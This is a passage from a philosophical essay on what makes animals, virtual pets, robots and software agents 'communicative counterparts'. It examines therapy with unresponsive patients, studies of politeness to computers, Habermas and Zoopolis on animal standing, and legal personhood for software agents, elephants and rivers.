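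The two cases fit the idea that attributions have to survive exchange, and they show that one person's impression is not enough. The staff accepted a code only when several of them had seen it, and they stopped regarding Vera's mother as a reliable observer because she kept to her reading when no one else supported it. Lindemann concludes that a third party is involved whenever people settle who counts as a social actor. This also protects the patient, because once the whole team recognises a code, a single therapist in a bad mood cannot withdraw that recognition. A dog in modern society lacks this protection, because in Lindemann's view he is a person only through his owner.

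But an attribution can fail even if the capacity is there. One therapist told Lindemann that patients sometimes needed ten times as long to react as healthy people, and that a response to music might come five minutes later. Sessions lasted only 30 to 60 minutes, and staff felt uncomfortable sitting and doing nothing. If a patient's answers took five minutes, a team that waited a few seconds would have missed them. Observers can also agree that a capacity is present when it is not, as presumably happened wherever a whole court believed that a pig had confessed.

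### Pets, bears and robots

Wrye (2009), in *Beyond Pets*, also defends the importance of treatment, but without Lindemann's interest in borderline patients. She argues that nothing is a pet by nature, and that people make an animal or a machine into a pet by investing emotion in it.

One of Wrye's examples is Timothy Treadwell, who spent long periods among grizzly bears in Alaska over thirteen years. He named most of them, sang and read to them, and called one, Mr. Chocolate, a good friend. In October 2003 a bear killed him and his companion. Many people in Werner Herzog's documentary *Grizzly Man* objected that he had treated the bears like pets, and Wrye asks why a bear could not be a pet.

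Wrye's main examples are virtual pets. A Tamagotchi is a creature on the screen of an egg-shaped toy. Its owner presses buttons to feed it, clean up after it and scold it. It can fall ill and die if the owner neglects it. Some owners held online funerals and wrote poems for their Tamagotchis. Wrye concludes that virtual pets actually are pets.

She may well be right, because "pet", like "weed", describes how people treat something. In 1975 Americans bought more than a million pet rocks, and they could call them pets without believing that the rocks responded. But "counterpart" also describes what the other party does. Treadwell's affection might have made the bears his pets, but whether they were counterparts depends on whether they responded to what he told them. The attack does not settle this, since people also get hurt by those they communicate with.

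Wrye also writes that virtual pets owe their status partly to their "intrinsic capabilities" and that pets, unlike ordinary toys, "play or act back". She cites an experiment in which young children judged a stuffed dog and Sony's robot dog Aibo to be much alike but behaved differently towards them. They explored the Aibo more, treated it more as a partner, and sometimes flinched when it moved. This difference in treatment may have been a response to what the robot could do.

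The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh takes a similar approach to robots. *Carving Up Participation* (Zebrowski and McGraw 2022) summarises him as shifting attention from what a robot is to how it appears to the person dealing with it, so that it does not first have to prove it is conscious. David Gunkel, another philosopher of technology, draws on Emmanuel Levinas to argue that people have to respond to another before they know what is inside it. Its standing therefore comes from their relation and not from a prior check of its properties. Both are mainly concerned with moral standing, but the same reasoning could apply to communicative counterparts.

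Their argument is persuasive about consciousness, which nobody can directly inspect in a robot or a neighbour, but much less persuasive about responsiveness. The therapists tested whether Vera's eye-closing depended on their questions by asking the opposite question and watching her response. They did not have to settle whether she was conscious. So someone can accept that hidden properties should not decide standing and still hold that capacity matters.

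### Politeness to computers

A common objection to the treatment view is that people respond socially to machines that have no relevant capacity. The best-known evidence comes from the communication researcher Clifford Nass and his colleagues, who held that "computers are social actors", meaning that people automatically apply social rules to computers.

Politeness is one such rule, but it is hard to study by asking people, because few would say they expect a computer to be polite. An article in Communications of the ACM compares computers with dogs. People tend not to criticise a dog to its face, even when its owner is away, which is hard to explain if the dog cannot understand the remark, yet they feel no obligation to thank a rock for being strong.

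In *Are People Polite to Computers?*, Nass, Moon and Carney (1999) tested politeness indirectly. Participants worked with a computer and then rated its performance. They rated it more kindly when they answered on the same computer than when they answered elsewhere, just as a guest praises a dinner more warmly to the cook than to a friend.

If treatment decided who is a counterpart, people's politeness toward the desktop computers of the 1990s would be an argument for including those computers. Few people would accept that, since the computers had no feelings to hurt and did not respond to the politeness. But later researchers have had trouble replicating the effect. In 2020 Leichtmann and Nitsch had 107 participants hold a short conversation with a robot and then evaluate it in one of three conditions. The results did not support the hypothesis that people would flatter the robot. With about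 36 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small effect.

*The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (2023) describes what it calls the first direct replication of the politeness study. The replication also found no effect. The proposed explanation is that people treat a technology as social while it is new and stop once they are used to it. On this view, people could stop treating chatbots as social within a generation.

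If that explanation is correct, people were polite to desktop computers, as if to spare their feelings, only until years of use taught them that politeness made no difference. The failed replications would then weaken the objection that people will treat any machine as social, and support the view that people adjust how they treat a machine to what it does. But the evidence is also consistent with the original effect having been small or accidental, and nobody can now repeat the experiment on people from the 1990s who had hardly used a computer.

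Politeness is a poor measure of whether someone has a communicative counterpart. A programmer may be curt with a coding agent and still treat its question about a date format as a question. Someone who bumps into a chair may apologise to it without expecting a reply.

### One-sided relationships

Critics of virtual pets and chatbots often call people's relationships with them "parasocial". Donald Horton and Richard Wohl introduced the term in 1956 for the sense of intimacy that audiences develop with performers on radio and television. A viewer who says good night to the newsreader every evening may feel she knows him, but he looks into the camera and says good night whether or not she is watching.

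A television newsreader is a difficult case for the view that capacity or treatment is enough. He has every capacity a counterpart could need, and the viewer treats him as speaking to her. But he isn't her counterpart, because nothing she says reaches him. If she writes him a letter and he replies, he becomes one.

The term "para-social" fits virtual pets less well. Wrye reports that Bloch and Lemish, who studied the Tamagotchi craze, applied it to relationships with the toys because a Tamagotchi has no individual personality and only fills the role of a dependant. That may be a reason to think the relationship shallow, but it is not one-sided in the way the viewer's is, because a Tamagotchi develops differently depending on whether its owner feeds or ignores it. The philosopher Slavoj Žižek objects instead that the toy makes all the demands and its owner merely reacts, though much the same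 may be true of a newborn and its parents.

In *Anthropomorphism as Social Affordance*, Maeda and Stark consider it a misperception when chatbot users think the programs capable of reciprocal, seemingly human communication. They connect such misperceptions with serious harms, including suicides among users of AI companions. The harms are a good reason for caution, but the word "misperception" covers two different beliefs. A user is right to believe that the program's reply depends on what she wrote. If she also believes that the program will miss her when she is gone, nothing in the exchange can show that. A real exchange can also be harmful, as when a con artist cheats someone out of money.

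### Seeing capacities that are not human

The chapter *Social Robots and Society* describes a disagreement about whether treating robots as if they were human is a mistake or can be useful and fitting. Johanna Seibt and her colleagues question an assumption behind this disagreement, that people who treat a robot socially must be projecting human qualities onto it. They suggested in 2020 that people often perceive real but non-human social capacities in the robot, and they call this "sociomorphing".

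Zebrowski and McGraw describe sociomorphing as direct perception that happens while people interact with a non-human, usually without deliberate thought. The perceived feature must be real and must at least slightly resemble a human social capacity. For instance, people can undress in front of a dog without embarrassment. If they were treating the dog as a small human, they would presumably ask it to leave the room.

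The person also considers how the other will understand her. Zebrowski has a dog that steals things, shows them to her and runs away, apparently because it wants to be chased. The angrier she gets, the more the dog runs. She can learn that her dog takes shouting as part of the game, and that standing still might work better, without believing that the dog planned to annoy her.

The concept of sociomorphing improves on the choice between projection and detached observation, and it describes Rex and his owner well. It also explains why treatment and capacity so often go together, since people treat things as they do partly because of what they perceive in them. But because sociomorphing by definition picks out real capacities, we still have to check whether the capacity is there in a given case. A person who feels that she has company cannot tell from the feeling alone whether she is perceiving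 a capacity or imagining one.

Zebrowski and McGraw recall how the sociologist Sherry Turkle met Cog, a robot at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Its head turned to follow her, and she was embarrassed to find herself pleased and competing with another visitor for its attention, even though she knew how limited the robot was. Cog did follow her movements, but following somebody with a camera is not the same as being interested in her, and her pleasure seems to have depended on the interest. To find out what Cog was responding to, she would have had to test it, for example by standing still while the other visitor moved.

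### Four difficult cases

Besides asking whether treatment or capacity decides, the table applies the suggestion that an attribution must survive exchanges in which it could fail.

| Is it a counterpart? | If treatment decides | If capacity decides | If the attribution must survive exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| A newborn whose parents talk to her | Yes | Not yet | Not yet, but probably soon |
| A woman with advanced dementia | While others address her | While she can respond | While she responds, at her own pace |
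| A virtual pet | Yes, to a devoted owner | Only in a very limited way | Yes, as far as its menu goes |
| A pet dog nobody speaks to | No | Yes | Not now, though he could become one |

An infant may not be a communicative counterpart when people first treat her as one, but she can become one partly because they do. Parents answer a newborn's hiccups as if she had made a remark. If treatment decides standing, she is already a counterpart, but a baby nobody talks to is not one and has missed nothing she was capable of. If capacity decides, the parents are for now talking to themselves. Neither view accounts for how the infant changes. The infants in Murray and Trevarthen's experiment who became distressed by a recording of their mothers could evidently sense that their mothers were no longer responding to them. They had presumably learned some of this from adults who left pauses for them and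 took whatever they did as their turn. Owners of soundboard dogs rely on the same process when they open the door after an accidental press.

This works only if the other party can learn. A person could answer the river for a lifetime without teaching it to take turns.

Suppose a woman with dementia no longer speaks, but sometimes squeezes her daughter's hand when the daughter visits and tells her the news. If the care home staff stop talking to the woman, then on the treatment view she ceases to be a counterpart to them, and it becomes hard to say that they are overlooking someone who could have answered. A defender of this view could reply, following Lindemann, that a single nurse cannot withdraw the recognition that others guarantee. But that protects the woman only as long as the others keep recognizing her, and the history of slavery gives little reason to rely on them.

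On the capacity view, the staff are overlooking her if she can still respond. The view also implies that if she one day loses that ability, her daughter will have lost a counterpart although her mother is alive. This conclusion is sad but not monstrous, because the mother keeps her full moral status and legal rights, and the daughter may have excellent reasons to go on talking. The view also requires people to be very sure that she can no longer respond, because it is easy to miss a hand squeeze that comes five minutes after the question.

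The virtual pet complicates the capacity view. A Tamagotchi isn't a trivial machine, because its state depends on how its owner has treated it. Its icons and buttons give the two of them a shared medium. It sometimes refuses what she offers, and she can scold it for refusing. It therefore responds to her and, in a small way, changes through their dealings. But it cannot take up anything its makers left off the menu, such as its owner's apology for forgetting to feed it.

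People who think standing depends on capacity can either accept the Tamagotchi as a very limited counterpart or require that a counterpart be able to handle moves nobody listed in advance. That requirement would exclude the Tamagotchi and keep Rex, who can work out a new game. It might also exclude the honeyguide, whose exchanges with people are all about bees' nests. Accepting counterparts by degrees seems to have fewer drawbacks, since hardly anyone is likely to confuse a Tamagotchi's few responses with a dog's.

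A final case is a dog that lives alone in a yard with an automatic feeder. Wrye says that people may ignore or abuse their pets, and she criticises defining pets by kindness because that leaves out abused ones. This is hard to reconcile with her claim that people make pets by investing emotion in them, since nobody has invested any in this dog. On the treatment view, the dog is not a counterpart, which seems right, but the view does not distinguish him from the feeder, which nobody addresses either. On the capacity view, the dog is already a counterpart, but so is every wolf that could learn to deal with people.

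The dog is better described as a possible counterpart. If a neighbour starts talking to him over the fence in the evenings, he may soon come when he hears her and bark when she turns to go. The feeder would still open at six however long she talked to it.

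## What standing a counterpart gains in morality, politics and law

Suppose the neighbour's evening talks make the yard dog a counterpart. He could already suffer before she spoke to him, and he still cannot vote or sue. But she and the dog now expect things of each other, and philosophers and lawyers disagree about how much standing those expectations give him.

### Duties to those who answer

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas holds that a moral norm is valid only if everyone it affects could accept it in an open argument. This "discourse ethics" has difficulty with animals, because a dog cannot join an argument about whether people may chain him up. Immanuel Kant, who also based morality on reason, taught that duties concerning animals are really duties to other humans, as *Interspecies Cosmopolitanism* notes. On this view, a man who beats his dog does wrong chiefly because he may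 come to treat people the same way.

In a 1991 book, which DRZE's *Jürgen Habermas* summarises, Habermas argued that people have duties to animals that are analogous to moral duties. He started from the idea that morality protects people because they are vulnerable in their dealings with one another. Higher animals take part in some of these dealings. They experience people as another party, and people meet them in the role of a second person, a "you". Animals don't fill this role completely because they cannot give or criticise reasons, so people have to look after their claims as a trustee would.

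*Habermas on Nature* (2016) finds similar remarks scattered through Habermas's work and argues that his theory can accommodate them if it distinguishes communication, which some animals are capable of, from discourse, which is beyond them.

The argument infers moral standing directly from being a counterpart. This works well for the yard dog but much less well for animals that nobody interacts with. The political philosopher Ladwig (2015), in *Animal Rights*, cites an estimate that about 500,000 of the 60 million pigs that German slaughterhouses kill each year wake up in the scalding water because workers have not stabbed them properly. Hardly any of those pigs was ever a "you" to anyone, but their suffering matters no less. Animal Ethics, an advocacy organisation, likewise argues from within discourse ethics that animals' interests belong in moral debate because its outcome affects them,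 whether or not they can speak in it.

Ladwig bases moral rights on interests instead. A being has a right when some aspect of its well-being is a weighty enough reason for somebody else to have a duty to that being. Somebody has to be able to claim the right, but it need not be the holder, or babies would have no rights. Animals have an interest in avoiding pain, in moving about and, Ladwig argues, in going on living, because death deprives them of whatever good time they had left. They have no interest in self-respect, since they have no idea of their own moral status and a law that ranks them below people cannot humiliate them.

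Habermas could answer the objection about wild animals in several ways, for example by saying that the relationship begins as soon as a person deals with the animal. A hunter stalking a deer watches where it is looking, and the deer listens for him. But nobody has dealt with the seabirds that an oil spill kills far from any shore, so it would follow that nobody owed them anything.

He could instead require only that the animal be able to take the role of a second person. This covers the seabirds, but it makes the actual relationship irrelevant, and it is hard to see why an unused ability to interact should matter more than the bird's pain. Or he could accept the gap and protect wild animals for other reasons, like the ethical and aesthetic ones he gave for preserving plants and species. Such reasons might support saving the seabird species, but they don't concern the individual bird caught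 in the oil.

So the objection succeeds against Habermas's argument as an account of which animals matter. The argument is better as an account of the additional duties people have to those they deal with. If the man who brought a broiler hen home and taught her to come when he calls now calls her to kill her, he uses her trust against her. A farmer who kills a hen just as painlessly in the shed does not, whatever else is wrong with killing her.

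The same issue arises with honeyguides. Some Hadza hunters burn or bury the leftover comb so that a hungry bird will soon guide them again. Anyone who finds this unfair must think the bird has earned something through the exchange, because it is no hungrier than a bird that never met a hunter.

These additional duties seem to require a party that can suffer or lose something. If a seller lies to a software purchasing agent about his costs, he may wrong the firm that uses it, but there is no comparable reason to think he has wronged the program. Habermas's argument also depends on vulnerability. The claim that a program has a welfare of its own needs evidence other than its skill at haggling.

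### Citizenship for domesticated animals

The Canadian political theorists Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka extend the argument to politics. In *Zoopolis* (2011), they accept that all sentient animals have basic rights, such as the right not to be killed or tortured, but point out that people also have rights that depend on which political community they belong to. A tourist in Paris has the same right as a Parisian not to be tortured, but she cannot vote for the mayor.

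They therefore distinguish animals by their relation to human society. Wild animals form sovereign communities that people should mostly leave alone. Undomesticated animals that live among people, such as pigeons and urban foxes, are "denizens". They have a right to stay but fewer mutual obligations with people than domesticated animals, which are fellow citizens.

In support of this last claim, Donaldson and Kymlicka argue that people brought the ancestors of domesticated animals into human society and bred them to depend on it, so people cannot now refuse these animals membership. They add that domesticated animals are capable of being citizens, because domestication presupposes trust, communication and cooperation, without which nobody could milk, ride or herd an animal.

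Meijer's *Political Communication with Animals* describes an account of citizenship in which a citizen must have and express a good of their own, comply with social norms, and help shape the terms on which everyone lives together. An animal can do these things through "dependent agency", an idea from work on people with severe intellectual disabilities. A person whom the animal knows and trusts works out what it wants and tells others.

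Suppose a town council plans to close the park where Rex runs off the lead. He cannot read the notice, but he pulls towards the park every morning and drags his feet on the way to the car park that might replace it. If his owner reports this at the hearing, Donaldson and Kymlicka would say that Rex has taken part in politics with her help.

The argument from ability fits some animals much better than others. Most broiler chickens have no occasion to cooperate with anyone, while wild honeyguides communicate and cooperate with people. Only the argument from history explains why citizenship should go to domesticated animals in particular, and it would apply even to a breed that could no longer communicate at all.

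Ladwig accepts part of the conclusion. He thinks domesticated animals should be members of a particular state, because some government has to be responsible for protecting them and for making others protect them. He admits that a pension for guide dogs or health insurance for pet pigs may sound ludicrous, but argues that people who make animals dependent on them cannot leave them to manage alone when they are sick or old.

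Ladwig rejects the other part, that animals are active citizens. Dogs in a park may get strangers talking and even start a debate about public space, as Donaldson and Kymlicka say, but the dogs are not trying to do this. They have no notion of a council, a vote or a community larger than their household and a few acquaintances, so in his view they influence politics without taking part in it. He also doubts that people really regard animals as free and equal participants, because nobody seriously blames an animal for failing to follow a norm it should have understood.

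Donaldson and Kymlicka make the strong reply that many human citizens cannot do these things either. Ladwig answers that people near the threshold should get the benefit of the doubt. He accepts that people clearly below it, such as those with very advanced dementia, are too equal members without being citizens in the full sense. His position is consistent, but it has a serious drawback, since campaigners for disabled people have fought for decades against exactly that kind of distinction.

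The two sides may differ little in practice, because both would want the council to find out what the dogs prefer. They disagree about the status of Rex's reluctance at the car park. Ladwig can use it as evidence of Rex's interests, as a vet uses a limp, while Donaldson and Kymlicka's view requires it to be a contribution to the decision. The definition of a counterpart helps here, because it depends on whether people take something as an answer or merely as an effect. When Rex's owner says "come on" and he sits down, he answers her, but he does not answer the council, because nothing he does depends on what it has asked. Rex is therefore a counterpart to his owner, who is herself the council's counterpart.

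Meijer thinks *Zoopolis* relies too heavily on such close relationships. Some domesticated animals dislike people or have had bad experiences with them, and others may have learned to want only what they can get. Wild animals and denizens also come into conflict with people, but have no trusted owner to report their wishes. She therefore looks for political communication in ordinary encounters, using Wittgenstein's idea that language is a collection of practices that share no single feature. Greeting, for instance, includes a wave, an email and a dog running to the gate.

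Her main example comes from a study of long-tailed macaques in Singapore, where new housing had spread into their habitat beside the Bukit Timah Nature Reserve. Residents who had moved there partly to be near nature fed the macaques, which drew the animals closer, and then complained that they stole food and frightened people. The National Parks Board had to deal with the complaints while protecting the macaques. The study mostly recommended educating residents. Meijer suggests working with the macaques as well, since they already respond to people's gaze, posture and tone of voice, and people respond to their calls. People could begin with a greeting ritual, which would acknowledge the macaques and might help to settle where each group's territory ends.

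She also proposes interpreters, who would know a species well and speak for it in public. Unlike an owner's private understanding of her dog, their work would be open to challenge, so others could hold them to account.

Meijer makes a good case that political communication can extend beyond domesticated animals. But when she describes the macaques as questioning the border between the two communities, she attributes to them a view about the border, and they may only want the food. They can plausibly tell people only how close they will come, or that they will keep away if a resident stands and stares. An interpreter can test even this by changing what residents do and checking whether the monkeys respond as she predicted. Without such a test, she would be in the same position as the lawyer at Autun, who spoke for rats that had told him nothing.

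### Separate admission to markets, politics and courts

Latour imagined a single assembly that would decide which new actors to admit. Teubner thinks no such body exists or is likely to exist. In his view, the economy, law, politics and science each have their own conditions for counting something as an actor, and an entity may meet those of one but not another.

His historical example is the trade union. At the start of the twentieth century, unions were already a force in politics but lacked the legal personhood of the companies they bargained with. Such disagreements persist. Many economists describe a firm as just a bundle of contracts between individuals, while courts grant the same firm constitutional rights.

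The conditions differ because people need to know different things about an actor in each setting. In a market they need to know what it prefers, which a purchasing agent shows with every bid. In a court they need to know which legally protected interest is at stake. An endangered species can have such an interest, although an environmental group has to assert it. Teubner therefore expects software agents to succeed in some markets and perhaps in court, but probably not in politics, and even less in morality and religion.

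Teubner adds that animals and software agents would enter the law for opposite reasons, even if lawyers used the same concepts for both. Rights for animals are defensive, because they bring animals into human society to protect them from it. Legal powers for software agents are productive, because they create new actors that can trade and make commitments. In that case, he writes, society needs protection from the agents. He mentions trading programs whose automatic reactions had already threatened to cause a stock market crash.

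This contrast shows that "rights for non-humans" covers more than one cause. Someone who wants to spare pigs the scalding tank has no reason to want purchasing agents to own property, and a bank that wants its trading software to make binding contracts need not care about animal welfare. The contrast also shows that being a counterpart does little by itself to determine which protections or powers a non-human needs. Rex and the purchasing agent are both counterparts, but Rex needs protection and has no use for the power to make contracts. The agent is useless to its firm without that power and, as far as anyone knows, needs no protection.

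### A contract that no human has read

American law already lets software form contracts between parties without making the software a person. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act is a 1999 model statute that every state except New York has enacted. Section 14 provides that the interaction of two parties' electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" the agents' actions or the resulting terms.

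Suppose a firm's purchasing agent and a paper mill's sales agent, both software, negotiate overnight and agree on 40 euros a case. By morning the market price has dropped to 35, and the firm wants to get out of the deal. Under older contract doctrine, it could have argued that a contract needs two parties who intend to make one, and that everyone at the firm was asleep. Section 14 removes this argument, so the deal binds both the firm and the mill.

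The contract is between the firm and the mill. The two programs that negotiated it have no rights under it and cannot sue or be sued. The statute doesn't require them to negotiate well, either. Teubner quotes a closely related definition, under which an electronic agent is any automated means "used independently to initiate an action or respond to electronic records" without human review. A thermostat that ordered heating oil whenever the tank ran low would qualify. The drafters' official comment treats such agents as tools whose users are responsible for the results, though it adds that courts may have to reconsider if programs learn to act autonomously.

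Mistakes are harder to deal with. A human buyer who types 40,000 instead of 40 into a website can cancel under section 10 of the same act if the site gave her no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. She must report it promptly, return the goods as instructed and not have benefited from them. The rule in effect penalises sellers whose software does not let buyers correct mistakes, which is one reason online shops ask customers to review their orders.

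Section 10 does not give the same protection when the purchasing agent itself orders 40,000 cases, because no individual made the error. The firm has to rely on the general law of mistake, under which a court often asks what one party believed and whether the other party knew that belief was wrong. Teubner wrote in 2007 that concepts such as intent, belief and deceit were made for people, and that lawyers would have to reinterpret them for programs.

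Singapore's Court of Appeal faced this problem in 2020. A fault on a cryptocurrency exchange had led trading programs to trade at about 250 times the market rate, and the exchange cancelled the trades. To decide whether the trader who profited had known of a mistake, the court examined his programmer's state of mind, and found for the trader. It could do this because the program was deterministic, meaning it always gave the same output for the same input. If a program has learned its strategy from thousands of negotiations, its programmer may never have thought about the price it accepted.

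According to Teubner, German courts have relied on a different distinction, between software that miscalculates a price and software that garbles it in transmission. A seller can withdraw from the contract only for the second kind of error. In the transmission case, from 2005, an online shop had offered a laptop for 245 euros instead of 2,650. Teubner cites a commentator who saw no good reason to treat the two kinds of error differently. Teubner thinks it is more promising to apply the law of agency, which already deals with intermediaries who make some decisions themselves.

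### Partial personhood and the three risks

That approach seems to require agents to be legal persons, or at least have some legal capacity. Gruber (2014), in *Legal Subjects and Partial Legal Subjects in Electronic Commerce*, replies that legal capacity has never been all or nothing. In German law, a child conceived but not yet born can inherit. Partnerships gradually acquired capacities of their own because businesses had long treated them as single actors.

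Gruber begins with a case that required no new legal subject. A woman used her husband's eBay account to advertise a necklace as Cartier-style. He had kept the password in a desk that she could open. In 2009 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that he could be liable as if he had placed the advertisement himself, because an eBay account identifies its holder to other traders. On Gruber's reading, the account had become part of the husband's legal identity.

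This works for an account, which does nothing by itself. If lawyers extended it to programs that make their own decisions, the user would become responsible for more and more conduct that he neither chose nor could foresee. Gruber therefore proposes to treat such programs as partial legal subjects. They could make binding declarations as something like a representative of the user. If necessary, they could also own some property, so that anyone they harmed could claim compensation from it, though compulsory insurance might work just as well.

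Gruber takes from the legal scholar Eugen Ehrlich the idea that legal capacity has two elements, being able to enter into legal relations and enjoying legal protection. Software agents would have some ability to enter into legal relations but no protection, whereas animals need protection and can do without that ability. This is Teubner's contrast in legal terms. Gruber would consider basic rights for machines only if they became members of human society, which he thinks would require a living or lifelike body with which people could empathise. This condition seems misplaced, because people already grow fond of chatbots that have no body, and their fondness is not evidence that the program has anything to protect.

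In *Digitale Rechtssubjekte?* ("Digital legal subjects?"), Teubner (2018) also rejects full personhood for software. He identifies three risks and argues that each calls for a legal status suited to the software's role. The autonomy risk comes from programs that make their own decisions. The composite risk arises when people and programs work together so closely that nobody can separate their contributions. The network risk arises when many programs interact. In a 2022 book, he and Anna Beckers matched each risk with a form of liability. The table applies these forms of liability to the paper trade.

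| Risk | Example | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | The purchasing agent decides to order 40,000 cases | Its user, as an employer pays for an employee's mistakes |
| Composite | A buyer and a program draft an offer together, and nobody can tell where the error came from | The joint enterprise, and so the people and firms behind it |
| Network | Hundreds of trading programs react to one another and the price collapses | A fund to which the industry contributes |

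Whether the program is a counterpart matters much only in the first case, because there the law has to compare the program's conduct with what one could expect of a competent agent. In the network case there may be no identifiable party. Langford (2025) observes in *Between social science and cognitive science* that in Teubner's later work the law extends personality to digital technology to protect society from its risks. On this account, the law does not grant personality in recognition of anything the software has earned.

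Others see less urgency. FIDIS's *Bridging the accountability gap* (2009), from a European research network on digital identity, concluded that courts could manage for the time being by stretching existing law, but predicted that software agents would eventually need limited personhood combined with strict liability (liability without fault). In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a status of "electronic person" for the most sophisticated robots. By 2020 it had reversed its position, stating that AI systems have no legal personality.

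### Elephants, rivers and artificial intelligence

Several American states have passed laws denying personhood to certain non-humans. Idaho's 2022 law covers artificial intelligence, animals, "environmental elements" and inanimate objects, and North Dakota excluded much the same list from its definition of a person in 2023. Utah's 2024 law forbids government bodies to recognise artificial intelligence, bodies of water, land, plants, animals, astronomical objects or the weather as persons. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would also bar AI from marrying, owning property or running a company.

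The ban on running companies addresses a real possibility. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued since 2014 that an American limited liability company could adopt an agreement binding it to do whatever a program decides, and then lose its last human member. The company would be the legal person, but the program would in effect exercise its rights. A statute that only denies the program personhood might not prevent this.

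None of these laws depends on whether something can answer. Utah's treats a language-model agent, a dog and a thunderstorm alike.

American courts have reached a similar result for animals. In 2022 the Nonhuman Rights Project, a campaign group, asked New York's highest court to release an elephant named Happy from the Bronx Zoo. It relied on habeas corpus, the procedure for challenging unlawful detention, and submitted expert statements on elephants' memory, communication and self-awareness. The court refused by five votes to two. The majority did not dispute that elephants are intelligent, but held that habeas corpus protects human liberty, and added that legal personhood is often tied to the ability to take on duties. In dissent, Judge Rowan Wilson pointed out that courts had once used habeas corpus to free enslaved people whom the law otherwise treated as property.

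The majority's remark about duties resembles Fenoglio's claim that a real participant must be accountable. It has the same weakness, because babies have no duties and nobody doubts that they are persons. In January 2025 Colorado's supreme court unanimously rejected a similar petition for five elephants at a zoo in Colorado Springs. The court stressed that it was deciding what "person" means in the state's habeas corpus law, not how highly anyone regarded elephants.

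Ecuador's constitution gives rights to nature, and in 2022 the country's Constitutional Court ruled that individual wild animals can hold rights. The case concerned Estrellita, a woolly monkey whom a librarian had kept at home for 18 years and who had learned to communicate with the family through gestures and sounds. In 2019 the authorities took her to a zoo, where she died within weeks. The court found that the authorities had violated her rights by moving her without considering her condition. It also found that taking her from the forest to live as a pet had violated her rights, although living with people had made her a communicative counterpart.

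Companies and rivers show even more plainly that legal personhood doesn't require an ability to answer. A shell company that nobody deals with is as much a legal person as a busy company whose staff answer its letters. FIDIS notes that some legal systems have treated funds and even ships as persons. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017, as part of a settlement with the Māori people who regard it as an ancestor. The river has rights, duties and liabilities. An office of two people acts in its name. The Māori tribes with interests in the river choose one of them, and the government chooses the other.

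A court needs someone to receive documents, present a defence and settle debts, but it can appoint a representative to do this for almost anything. Whether the represented party can answer affects what the representative has to do. A guardian for Rex could be required to watch what he chooses and change her mind when he resists, but that requirement would be pointless for a river's guardian. Happy could have had a guardian of either kind, so her inability to address the judges was no obstacle to making her a legal person.
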